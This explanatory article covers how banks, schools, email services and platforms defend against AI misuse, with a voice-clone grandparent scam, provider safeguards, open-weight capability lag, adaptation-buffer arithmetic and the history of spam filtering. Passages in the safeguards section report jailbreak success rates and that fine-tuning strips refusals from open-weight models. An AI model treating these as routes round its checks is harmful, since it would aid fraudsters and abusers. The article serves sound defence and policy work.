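# How schools, email services, banks and platforms defend against AI misuse when developers' safeguards fail

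## Provider safeguards and downstream defences

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) means using an AI system for something harmful or dishonest, such as defrauding a pensioner, breaking into a company's computers, making a sexual image of a classmate, or handing in an essay that a chatbot wrote. The companies that make or host AI models try to stop misuse with *provider safeguards*, which are controls on the model or on the service people use to access it. *Downstream institutions*, such as schools, banks, email services and online platforms, try to stop misuse where it causes harm, but they have no control over the model.

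Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observed in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI have mostly concentrated on the model and its release. But users find ways round controls on models, and anyone can download some models and run them without those controls. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) rated the controls only modestly effective even on models that a company hosts itself, and concluded that managing the remaining misuse means working on its downstream effects.

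### One scam, from model to loss

Voice-cloning software uses a short recording of a person to produce new speech in the same voice. It can dub films and restore speech to people who have lost it through illness. Fraudsters can also use it for the "grandparent scam", an old fraud in which a caller poses as a young relative who has crashed a car or landed in jail and needs money at once.

Voice-cloning fraud now takes little equipment. The Consumer Federation of America described its tests of Speechify, a company that sells synthetic voices, in its *Draft Complaint* (2026) to US attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Speechify's software needs between 5 and 60 seconds of someone's speech to clone their voice, and the cheapest plan that includes cloning is advertised at $19 a month. The testers had synthetic voices read a script in which a frightened grandchild, under arrest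 after a car accident, asks for $5,000 in bail by wire transfer or payment app and begs the grandmother not to tell the parents. A real fraudster would still have to place the call and persuade the grandmother to pay.

| Step | What happens in the scam | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| A capability exists | A company trains a model that can imitate a voice | The provider |
| Someone gets access | The fraudster opens an account or downloads a model | The provider, if it hosts the model |
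| Someone makes the content | The fraudster produces the grandchild's plea | The provider, if it hosts the model |
| The content reaches the victim | The grandmother's phone rings | The telephone company, or the platform that carries the message |
| The victim acts | She believes the voice and orders a payment | Her family and her bank |
| The money goes | The payment arrives in the fraudster's account | Her bank and the bank that receives it |
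| Recovery, or none | The money comes back, or it does not | The banks, the courts, anyone whom the law obliges to repay her |

The provider has little influence once the audio exists, because it does not carry the call and knows nothing about the grandmother or her savings. Her bank can see an elderly customer sending $5,000 to a stranger's account, but ordinarily does not hear the conversation that led to it. Fraudsters can also now change their voices live during a call, as Brookman (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the consumer group Consumer Reports in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. A hosted model may then still be running while the victim is on the line, and the provider could cut it off if it had some way of knowing what the call was for.

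### What the provider can do

*Refusal training* changes the model itself. Developers reward answers that human raters prefer, so that a chatbot learns to decline requests such as one for a scam script. They also use adversarial training, in which they gather prompts that trick the model into complying and train it to resist them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls adversarial training effective but imperfect.

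Refusals matter mainly for chatbots. A voice-cloning model reads out whatever text it receives, so the nearest equivalent is a *filter*, a separate check on what goes into a model or what comes out of it. Consumer Reports has recommended filters that catch phrases common in fraud. The Consumer Federation of America found no working filter of this kind at Speechify, whose voices also read out a fake demand for unpaid postage and a fake call from the tax authorities. ElevenLabs, another voice-cloning company, filters by voice. Under the policy in its *What are No-Go Voices?*, it blocks clones that closely resemble the voices of prominent public figures. This doesn't protect ordinary people, such as a grandson whose voice is cloned for a scam call.

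*Account checks* screen the person making the request. ElevenLabs requires contact and payment details from everyone who clones a voice and uses them to turn away accounts with links to fraud, according to its *An update on our preparation for elections*. Providers can also check that the speaker has agreed to the cloning, but their practice has varied widely. Brookman recounted that Consumer Reports researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio, using products from six companies. They succeeded easily with four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo), where the only obstacle was a box to tick or a similar declaration. Descript and Resemble AI required the customer to speak a particular phrase first. By July 2026 Speechify was showing users a script to read aloud, but the Consumer Federation of America alleges that the software never compares the recording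 with the script and that users can upload a file instead of reading it.

*Monitoring* mostly catches misuse after it has happened. The provider runs classifiers over what its customers make, has staff investigate suspicious cases and closes accounts that break its rules. Fortune reported one such closure in *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). The ban could stop further recordings from the account, but it came after automated calls had already played a fake recording of the US president to New Hampshire voters. ElevenLabs' own detector rated a cleaned-up copy of the recording an 84% match with the company's technology.

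The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider monitoring a far easier technical problem than building safety into a model. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil, they argue that a model receives a request without its context. A phishing email looks like any other email, and the malicious part is in the web page or attachment it lures the reader to open, which the model never sees. To be sure of refusing phishing emails, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all. An investigator reviewing an account afterwards can examine perhaps hundreds of requests, and sometimes the completed attack as well.

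The grandchild's plea fits this argument, since a radio dramatist might want the same lines. The voice fits it less well, because a provider can test whether the speaker has consented before the fraudster enters any script. Two of the six companies were trying to do so in 2025. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues more generally that some measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that a blanket rule in either direction is unhelpful.

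Everything described so far, apart from the training, assumes that the provider runs the model. But anyone can download an *open-weight model* and run it on their own computer, because the developer has published its weights, the numbers, adjusted during training, that turn an input into an output. There is then no account to check and no record for the company to inspect, and the user can remove any filter. Any refusals the developer trained into the weights are still there at first, but a user can train them out. Publication is also irreversible, as Bengio and colleagues stress. A hosting site can take the files down, which will deter casual users, but it cannot remove the copies that people have already saved. For a voice-cloning model of this kind, the provider controls only the first row of the table and the decision to release.

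### Changing the capability or adapting to it

Bernardi and colleagues generalise the division between providers and downstream institutions. They trace harm from AI along a chain of five links: developers build a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, an initial harm follows, and that harm has further impact. *Capability-modifying* interventions, which include all the provider safeguards above, act on the first two links by changing what AI systems can do or who can get hold of them. *Societal adaptation* takes the capability and its spread as given and reduces the damage that follows. The distinction comes from climate policy, which separates cutting emissions from adjusting to the warming that happens anyway.

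Adaptation measures avoid, defend against or remedy harm, depending on where in the rest of the chain they act. Whoever applies the framework to a real case must decide what counts as the initial harm, because the paper does not specify it. For the grandparent scam, a convenient choice is the moment when the money leaves the grandmother's account.

*Avoidance* makes the fraudster less likely to attempt the call, either by withholding something the scam needs or by threatening punishment. Fraudsters need a telephone line, some knowledge of the family and an account in which to receive the money, so a bank that carefully checks who is opening accounts is practising avoidance, even if it knows nothing about the intended victim. A prison sentence comes long after the crime, but Bernardi and colleagues class it as avoidance because the threat of it deters fraudsters beforehand.

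*Defence* assumes that the scam call has got through and tries to stop the victim from paying. Much of it falls to the family. Brookman quoted several stories to the subcommittee that Consumer Reports had collected from its members. One grandfather was preparing to pay until he realised that in a real emergency he would have heard from the caller's mother. A parent in Minnesota, shaken by what sounded like a daughter crying, checked a location-sharing app and saw that the daughter was at home. A member in New York went to the bank to withdraw $5,000. The teller said it was a scam, but the member was sure the voice was the grandson's and did not believe her.

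People who answer a request for stories are not a representative sample, so these accounts can't show how often a teller's warning works. The New York case does illustrate that a warning works only if the customer finds it more convincing than the voice, while a hold on the payment works whether or not the customer is convinced. But a hold also delays payments from customers whose grandchildren really are in trouble.

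A hold also works whether or not the voice is a clone. The FTC ran a public competition for ideas against voice-cloning harms, and its *Voice Cloning Challenge Rules* list three points at which an entry could intervene: keeping unauthorised users away from the software, detecting a cloned voice in real time, and checking a recording afterwards. All three concern the audio, and the last two require telling real speech from synthetic. A bank that questions an unusual transfer doesn't need to make that distinction, so its check will also stop a skilled human mimic. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses against phishing because these work equally well whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

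*Remedy* limits the harm after a loss has happened. The receiving bank might freeze the money before the fraudster moves it on, or an insurer or the grandmother's own bank might repay her. Bernardi and colleagues note that enough compensation can reduce the final impact on a person to nothing. That is true of her bank balance, but unless someone recovers the money from the fraudster, repayment only moves the loss to whoever repays her.

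Another argument for adaptation is that restricting a capability also restricts its good uses. A ban on voice cloning would affect patients who have lost their speech as well as fraudsters, whereas a hold on suspicious payments would not affect those patients. However, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that downstream defences place a great burden on the rest of society, while developers keep the profits from the beneficial uses. It is also unclear how well such defences work. Bengio and colleagues looked at measures for building *resilience*, meaning a society's capacity to adapt to harm, withstand it and recover from it, and found little concrete evidence that they work against AI risks in particular.

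### Adaptation lag

Societies have adapted to dangerous technologies before, usually slowly. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, gives the example of motor traffic. Road deaths rose with the number of vehicles until around 1970, then began to fall even as the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, enforced speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. Bernardi and colleagues point out that decades passed between a wide understanding of the danger of smoking and the measures to reduce it.

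Four dates allow a comparison between institutions as different as a bank and a school:

1. The capability becomes publicly available.
2. Someone first documents its misuse at scale.
3. A rule or default that binds the institution takes effect.
4. Someone measures a fall in the harm.

*Adaptation lag* is the time between a capability becoming publicly available and a defence against its misuse taking effect. In an invented example, a cloning service opens to the public in January 2023, a regulator counts thousands of cases in 2024, banks must delay suspicious payments from January 2026, and a study finds lower losses in 2027. The lag is three years, and it takes at least another year to learn whether the rule worked. The lag can be negative if an institution prepares its defence before the capability arrives. Policy researcher Helen Toner's *adaptation buffer* is a different interval, which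 runs from when one of the most advanced models first reaches a dangerous capability to when that capability is widely accessible.

Each date involves some judgement. Public availability should mean that a person without special skills can use the capability. For voice cloning, this points to the first cheap commercial services rather than the first laboratory demonstration. Documentation at scale means a count or a survey, since a single case shows only that the misuse is possible. The third date includes defaults, meaning settings that apply to every customer unless someone changes them, because they can protect people who have never heard of the threat. It excludes advice that an institution is free to ignore. Because rules bind within a jurisdiction, the lag for one capability may differ between countries.

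A rule can be in force without reducing harm. An institution can comply in a way that achieves nothing, much as Speechify, if the complaint is right, asks for a script that its software never checks. Fraudsters can also move to a bank or payment method that the rule does not cover. The third and fourth dates therefore have to stay separate, and the fourth will be blank for many defences. A blank may mean that the defence failed, or only that nobody has measured its effect.

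The effect of these defences is hard to measure. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, according to FTC figures cited by the Consumer Federation of America, and reported losses have nearly tripled since 2020. The total includes scams with and without cloned voices, and excludes unreported losses. If it fell next year, the cause might be a new rule for banks or a change in how many victims come forward. Crediting the rule would require a comparison, for instance between banks that had to follow it and similar banks that did not.

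## Why provider safeguards fail, and how much time that leaves

Provider safeguards can give downstream institutions time to prepare, because a bank doesn't need a defence against something fraudsters can't yet do. That time lasts until people get round the safeguards or find another model without them. Safeguards don't delay some kinds of misuse at all, because nothing in the request looks wrong.

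### How safeguards lose their effect

Users can sometimes trick a hosted model into answering a request that its developer trained it to refuse. An interim update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported developers' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Attackers who had ten tries at getting round a model's safeguards succeeded about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, so a safeguard could stop 93% of attempts and still fail against half of the attackers who tried ten times. The ten-try success rate had been falling slightly, and later models may resist better.

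Account checks can fail because a person who passes them may sell access to people the provider would have turned away. The provider can close the account once it notices, but until then its records link other people's requests to the reseller.

Some providers apply weak controls. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison, but seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models. No common standard obliges providers to match one another, so the strictest provider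 gives a bank little protection if fraudsters can go to a lax one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

A small amount of further training often removes the refusals that developers train into an open-weight model, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a safety organisation, so this is partly a developer's account of the limits of its own products. Removing safeguards from the largest models takes skill and computing power that most fraudsters lack, but one capable team can do it and publish the altered model for everyone else to download. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it for a harmless purpose.

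Labels on AI-made content have the same problem. A company that hosts an image generator can mark every picture it produces, but someone running a downloaded model can leave the mark out. A platform that relies on such marks will miss pictures made this way.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo than developers' other safeguards, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never had. Tse and colleagues note, however, that a user may still be able to supply the missing information. Filtering suits specialised knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen, better than ordinary skills, because a chatbot that couldn't write a convincing letter would hardly be useful.

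In October 2026 Moonshot, another Chinese developer, said it had reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, whose weights it was about to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then tested the model on three simulated computer networks. It found that Kimi performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) that Anthropic had released in June. No open-weight model had reached this level before, according to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi might have done better still without Moonshot's curbs, but even with them it was about as capable on these tests as one of the strongest closed models had been five months earlier.

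### Requests that look innocent

Even if every safeguard worked perfectly, a student could still ask a chatbot for 1,500 words on the causes of the First World War, and a fraudster could still ask for a polite reminder that an invoice is overdue. Nothing in either request would justify a refusal. The misuse happens later, when the student hands in the essay as their own work or the fraudster sends the reminder, with their own account number on it, to a company that owes the money to somebody else.

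Narayanan and Kapoor draw on cases like these in AI Snake Oil (2024) to argue that safety is not a property of a model, since the model receives the request but can't detect how the answer will be used. Better training against trickery doesn't help in these cases, because the fraudster hasn't tricked the model.

Even a model that never wrote a false sentence could help a propagandist by summarising real news stories, to which the propagandist would separately add misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media research finding that true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did.

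A request for sexual images of a child is harmful in every context, so a model needs no information about the user's plans to refuse it correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this as an exception to their argument and say that training models to refuse such requests is important. They originally listed non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images made or shared without the consent of the person shown, as another exception. A reader persuaded them that NCII was an example of their rule, since a model cannot determine whether the person has consented.

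They nevertheless think it worthwhile for developers to refuse all requests for nudes, as many do. Some users lose a legitimate use, but that loss is small compared with the loss from refusing to write any emails. The argument is therefore less absolute than the paper's title. A model can refuse harmful requests without knowing their context if society can do without the innocent requests that resemble them. No requests for images of child abuse are innocent, some requests for nudes are, and nearly all requests for emails and essays are.

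Even where refusal makes sense, it protects children only while it stays in place, and offenders can remove it by changing the model. Bengio and colleagues reported in their 2025 update that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI child abuse imagery.

Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about models that return a piece of text or an image. Models now also carry out long tasks themselves. Breaking into a network step by step involves a model in much more of the crime than drafting an email does, which gives the company hosting the model more evidence to act on. That evidence still may not show whether the break-in is a crime, because a security tester with the network owner's permission would ask the model to take the same steps.

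### How far open-weight models trail

Where a hosted model's safeguards work, they protect downstream institutions until an open-weight model has the same capabilities. Researchers usually estimate this delay by finding the first closed model that scored as well on a test as a given open-weight model, then counting the time between the two.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag between open-weight and closed models with an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights. It grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, so it depends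 partly on when it is measured. It also varies between releases: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

Other groups use different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, uses one index for general ability and another for cybersecurity. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks on simulated networks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated a lag from the length of tasks that models can complete. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a set of research priorities from an international meeting, gave a range of estimates based on common benchmarks.

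CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI treated models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding at it. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together from the models' successes and failures, then looked for the American model whose ability was closest to DeepSeek's.

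| Measurement | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
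| CAISI, May 2026 | Ability in five fields, partly on non-public tests | About 8 months |
| Bengio and colleagues, July 2026 (Singapore Consensus) | Range across capabilities | 3 to 12 months |

The lag used to be longer, at least in some fields. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. UK AISI measured 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025. By December 2026, after testing Kimi K3.1 Pro, UK AISI thought the lag had stayed about the same since July, while the best downloadable models had become better at hacking.

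### Why the gap in misuse may differ

The estimates in the table differ partly because of who chose the tests. V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, but one about eight months old on those that CAISI had chosen before seeing the results. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analysed 17 benchmarks, similarly found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Models can score higher on public tests because developers prepare for them or because the questions end up in the training data, so the shortest estimates may be too short.

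General ability is also a poor guide to any particular kind of misuse. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind in general ability when it came out in July 2026. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities (2026)* gave it 41 software flaws to exploit. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. GLM-5.2, by contrast, was less far behind in hacking than in overall ability. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of a closed model released six months earlier, and its hacking ability similar to that of one released four months earlier.

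These comparisons also measure the closed models' full abilities. For the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the outer safeguards that the American models have in public use. An attacker who can't get past those safeguards might get more help from a weaker open-weight model that refuses nothing. For that attacker, the gap in usable ability could be much shorter than the gap in test scores, or there might be none.

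Price can matter as much as ability. At the developers' listed prices, one long simulated attack cost UK AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker with many possible targets may prefer 70 attempts with it to one with Claude. Running a large model privately, however, requires expensive hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year. A well-funded criminal group can therefore use an open-weight model soon after its release, while someone with an ordinary gaming computer may have to wait for a smaller model to match it.

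UK AISI's simulated networks have no staff or security software defending them, so success there overstates what a model could do to a well-run bank. The institute also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

None of the measurements in the table covers models that generate voices or images. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test built from photographs of furniture assembly, but that test measures how well models understand pictures, not how well they generate them. Banks also could not use a ranking of voice models by quality to judge how much time they have, because a grandparent scam only needs a voice good enough to pass on the telephone. Once a downloadable model can produce one, it doesn't matter to the fraudster that a hosted model sounds better. A more useful test would play clones from both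 kinds of model to relatives over a phone line and count how many believed them. For images, the widespread use of modified open-weight generators to make child abuse material is evidence that offenders already find these models good enough.

### The adaptation buffer

The level of ability needed to fool a grandmother with a scam call or break into a bank doesn't rise when a better model comes out. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes such *fixed-capability* targets from *frontier* targets, which concern whatever the most advanced models can do at the time. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but once a model has reached a given level, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Toner writes that it often takes only a couple of years to go from needing a world-class computing cluster to using a high-end gaming chip in a laptop.

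This makes it hard to keep a dangerous capability scarce. Toner compares it with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, governments could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a given AI capability would likewise have to cover more and more people and computers, and would become less effective.

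Toner recommends using the adaptation buffer, the time before the capability spreads, to prepare for it. The buffer can begin even before any model has the capability, with a clear forecast of it. When developers' tests suggested that their models were close to helping novices make known pathogens, Toner considered the buffer for that capability already open. Its length is therefore

**buffer = warning before first release + delay until wide availability**

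Better forecasting gives defenders more warning of dangerous AI abilities. Developers can also give more warning by testing their unreleased models for these abilities and publishing the results, because a bank cannot prepare for an ability that only the developer's staff know about.

Keeping weights private for longer increases the delay. Toner supports limited measures of this kind but rejects the indefinite restrictions that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed. Staged release is a mild form of such a measure. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let selected security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model, then opened access more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

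Whether the buffer is long enough depends on the institution:

**exposed time = time the institution needs − buffer**

A negative answer means that the defence is ready early, and the exposed time is zero.

A hypothetical bank identifies telephone customers by their voices. It learns that a new model can defeat this check three months before the developer releases the model, with safeguards that stop people from using it against banks. An open-weight model with the same ability comes out six months after that release, so the bank's buffer is 3 + 6 = 9 months. The bank starts replacing its check as soon as it learns of the threat, but it needs 16 months to choose a new one, install it and move its customers over. It is therefore exposed for 16 − 9 = 7 months.

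Its adaptation lag is longer, at 13 months, because the count starts on 1 April, when the public could first use the capability. The extra six months are the time gained from the provider's safeguards.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Case | Buffer | Exposed time |
|---|---|---|
| The example as given | 9 months | 7 months |
| An open-weight model catches up in 3 months | 6 months | 10 months |
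| An open-weight model catches up in 12 months | 15 months | 1 month |
| Fraudsters get past the safeguards on the day of release | 3 months | 13 months |
| The bank ignores the warning and starts on the day of release | 6 months | 10 months |

The Singapore Consensus range of 3 to 12 months would leave this bank exposed for ten months at the low end and one month at the high end, which is too wide a spread for precise planning. Ignoring the warning lengthens the bank's exposure as much as an open-weight model arriving three months sooner would.

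The lag of open-weight models does not matter for essays and payment reminders, because hosted chatbots will write both from the day they are released, even with every safeguard working as intended. Defenders' only buffer is therefore the warning they get before release. A school that had three months' warning and needed 16 months to change its assessments would be exposed for 13 months.

Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. Someone might discover a technique that makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking, and the new ability would then spread without delay. Several threats might also arrive at once. Even without such surprises, the delay can be short compared with the time institutions need. Claude Mythos 5 was released in June 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were published five months later, in November. That gap is less than a third of the 16 months in the example.

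Developers and governments have more influence over the buffer than a bank does, but a bank can shorten the 16 months. An institution needs less time if its defence doesn't depend on how the attacker made the content. When voice cloning improves, a bank that already delays suspicious transfers can adjust its rules, while one that identifies customers by voice has to replace that check.

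## Spam and phishing: filtering at the mailbox

Email services have fought unwanted mail for almost thirty years, so most of their defences are older than the AI models that now write much of it. *Spam* is unsolicited bulk mail, usually sent to sell something. *Phishing* is mail that tricks readers into giving away a password, opening a harmful file or paying the wrong person. *Spear phishing* is phishing tailored to its recipient. In *business email compromise* (BEC), the attacker typically poses as a colleague or supplier to get a company to send money.

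A mail service usually can't tell whether an AI model wrote a message, but it can check which server delivered it, how that server has behaved before and how many similar messages arrived the same day.

### The first wave of spam

Spam became a nuisance in the mid-1990s, when businesses began to use the internet. In April 1994 two American lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, flooded Usenet discussion groups with advertisements for help with the US green card lottery. Email soon filled with advertising too, because sending another thousand messages cost almost nothing.

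One of the first shared defences was the *blocklist*. According to RFC Editor's *RFC 5782*, a technical document on such lists, the engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie started listing the internet addresses of machines that had sent them spam in 1997. At first, network managers could use the list only to refuse all traffic from those machines. Vixie (2008) recalled in *History Question* that a colleague adapted it on 3 October 1997 so that mail servers could look up a sender and refuse only its email. The lookup used the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of names and addresses.

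A spammer could evade a blocklist by moving to another machine, so programmers also tried to recognise spam by its content. In *A Plan for Spam*, Paul Graham (2002) described spending six months writing filtering rules by hand. Filtering on the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the legitimate mail. But catching the last few per cent required stricter rules, which flagged more legitimate mail.

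Graham then used a program to estimate, from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, the probability that a message containing a given word was spam. For each new message, the program combined the probabilities of the fifteen words that gave the strongest evidence either way, and treated the message as spam if the result was above 90%. In one borderline message, "madam" and "promotion" counted towards spam while "sorry" and "shortest" counted against it, and the result was 90.27%.

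Graham tested a Bayesian filter on a single mailbox, where it missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and wrongly flagged no legitimate ones. The mailbox's owner wrote about a programming language called Lisp, which no spammer ever mentioned, so the result is weak evidence of how well a filter would work for millions of people. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham acknowledged two earlier papers on the idea, both from 1998. The better one described a filter that caught 92% of spam and wrongly flagged 1.16% of legitimate mail.

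The US Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003, and it took effect the next month. The act allowed unsolicited advertising by email but required honest sender details, a postal address and a working way to opt out, rules that criminals could ignore. Graham had suggested a year earlier that stricter laws might not reduce how much spam people send but could still help filters, because filters can easily recognise the legal small print in a message.

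Forged addresses were a separate problem, since the original email system lets a sender write any address in the "From" line. Three standards for *sender authentication* address this:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework, 2006). The owner of a domain, such as example.com, publishes a list in DNS of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving service checks the delivering server against the list. However, it looks up the domain in the return address, which readers rarely see, and not the one in the "From" line.
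- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail, 2007). The sending server adds a digital signature to each message, and the domain's owner publishes the key for checking it. A valid signature shows which domain signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance, 2012). The domain in the "From" line must match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail: do nothing, quarantine them as suspicious, or reject them.

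A fraudster might put a bank's address in the "From" line and send the message from a rented server. SPF and DKIM could both pass for the fraudster's own domain, but DMARC would fail because that domain doesn't match the bank's. If the fraudster instead registered a domain that resembles the bank's and set up all three standards correctly, every check would pass, because the checks verify which domain sent a message, not whether its owner is honest.

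### Combining the evidence

A Bayesian filter can weigh authentication and sending history in the same way as words. For each piece of evidence it needs a *likelihood ratio*, which is how common that evidence is in spam divided by how common it is in legitimate mail. It multiplies these ratios by the prior odds, which come from the *base rate*, the share of all incoming mail that is spam:

**final odds = prior odds × wording × authentication × sending history**

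In a hypothetical mail service, half of all incoming messages are spam, so the prior odds that a message is spam are 1 to 1. A certain kind of sales talk appears in 40% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, a likelihood ratio of 20. A quarter of spam fails authentication, against 5% of legitimate mail, so a failure has a ratio of 5 and a pass has a ratio of 75/95, or about 0.8. A sudden mailing to thousands of people from a domain only a few days old is ten times as common among spammers as among legitimate senders, a ratio of 10.

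The final odds are 1 × 20 × 5 × 10 = 1,000 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%. If the spammer has a chatbot rewrite the message to read like ordinary mail, the wording ratio drops to 1 and the odds drop to 50 to 1. The probability is still 98%, above Graham's threshold of 90%.

| Message | Wording | Authentication | History | Final odds | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk spam with the usual sales talk | 20 | 5 | 10 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
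| The same spam, rewritten by AI | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 98% |
| AI-written spam that passes authentication | 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 89% |
| AI-written phishing from a colleague's hijacked account | 1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 4% |
| A small club's newsletter from a badly configured server | 0.1 | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 60% |
| The same newsletter, once ordinary wording proves nothing | 1 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 94% |

Wording still matters in some of these cases. The spam that passes authentication scores just under the threshold, but it would have scored over 99% with the usual sales talk. The message from the hijacked account gets through easily because both remaining signals point to a trusted colleague.

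AI-written spam can cause a service to lose legitimate mail even when the service catches the spam. The newsletter's chatty, harmless wording used to count in its favour and outweigh its badly configured server. If spam reads just as harmlessly, the filter can no longer treat that wording as evidence that the newsletter is legitimate, and the newsletter goes to the junk folder.

Multiplying the ratios is a simplification because the signals are not independent. A spammer with a new domain is also more likely to have set it up badly. Real filters are more elaborate. Graham guessed in 2002 that spammers would find it harder to disguise a message's technical headers than its text, and the example shows why that matters more now.

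### Rules for bulk senders

Authentication helps a filter most when nearly all legitimate senders use it, because failing it is then much stronger evidence of spam. For years, many legitimate senders did not use it. In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail addresses. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching users then fell by 75%.

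Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders in February 2024. Google's rules apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts in a day. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, these senders must use SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC policy, offer a one-click way to unsubscribe from marketing, and keep the share of their messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Google enforced the rules gradually and increased its rejections in November 2025. Microsoft's authentication requirements for senders of more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com took effect on 5 May 2025, according to its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*. Messages that don't meet these requirements can be returned with an error, which Microsoft explains in *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*.

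Google later said that the 2024 rules had cut unauthenticated messages to Gmail users by 65%, or 265 billion messages in 2024. The figures come secondhand from Forbes and Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, and Valimail sells authentication services. Even if the figures are accurate, they measure compliance, since the count falls just as much when a spammer sets up authentication as when a legitimate business does.

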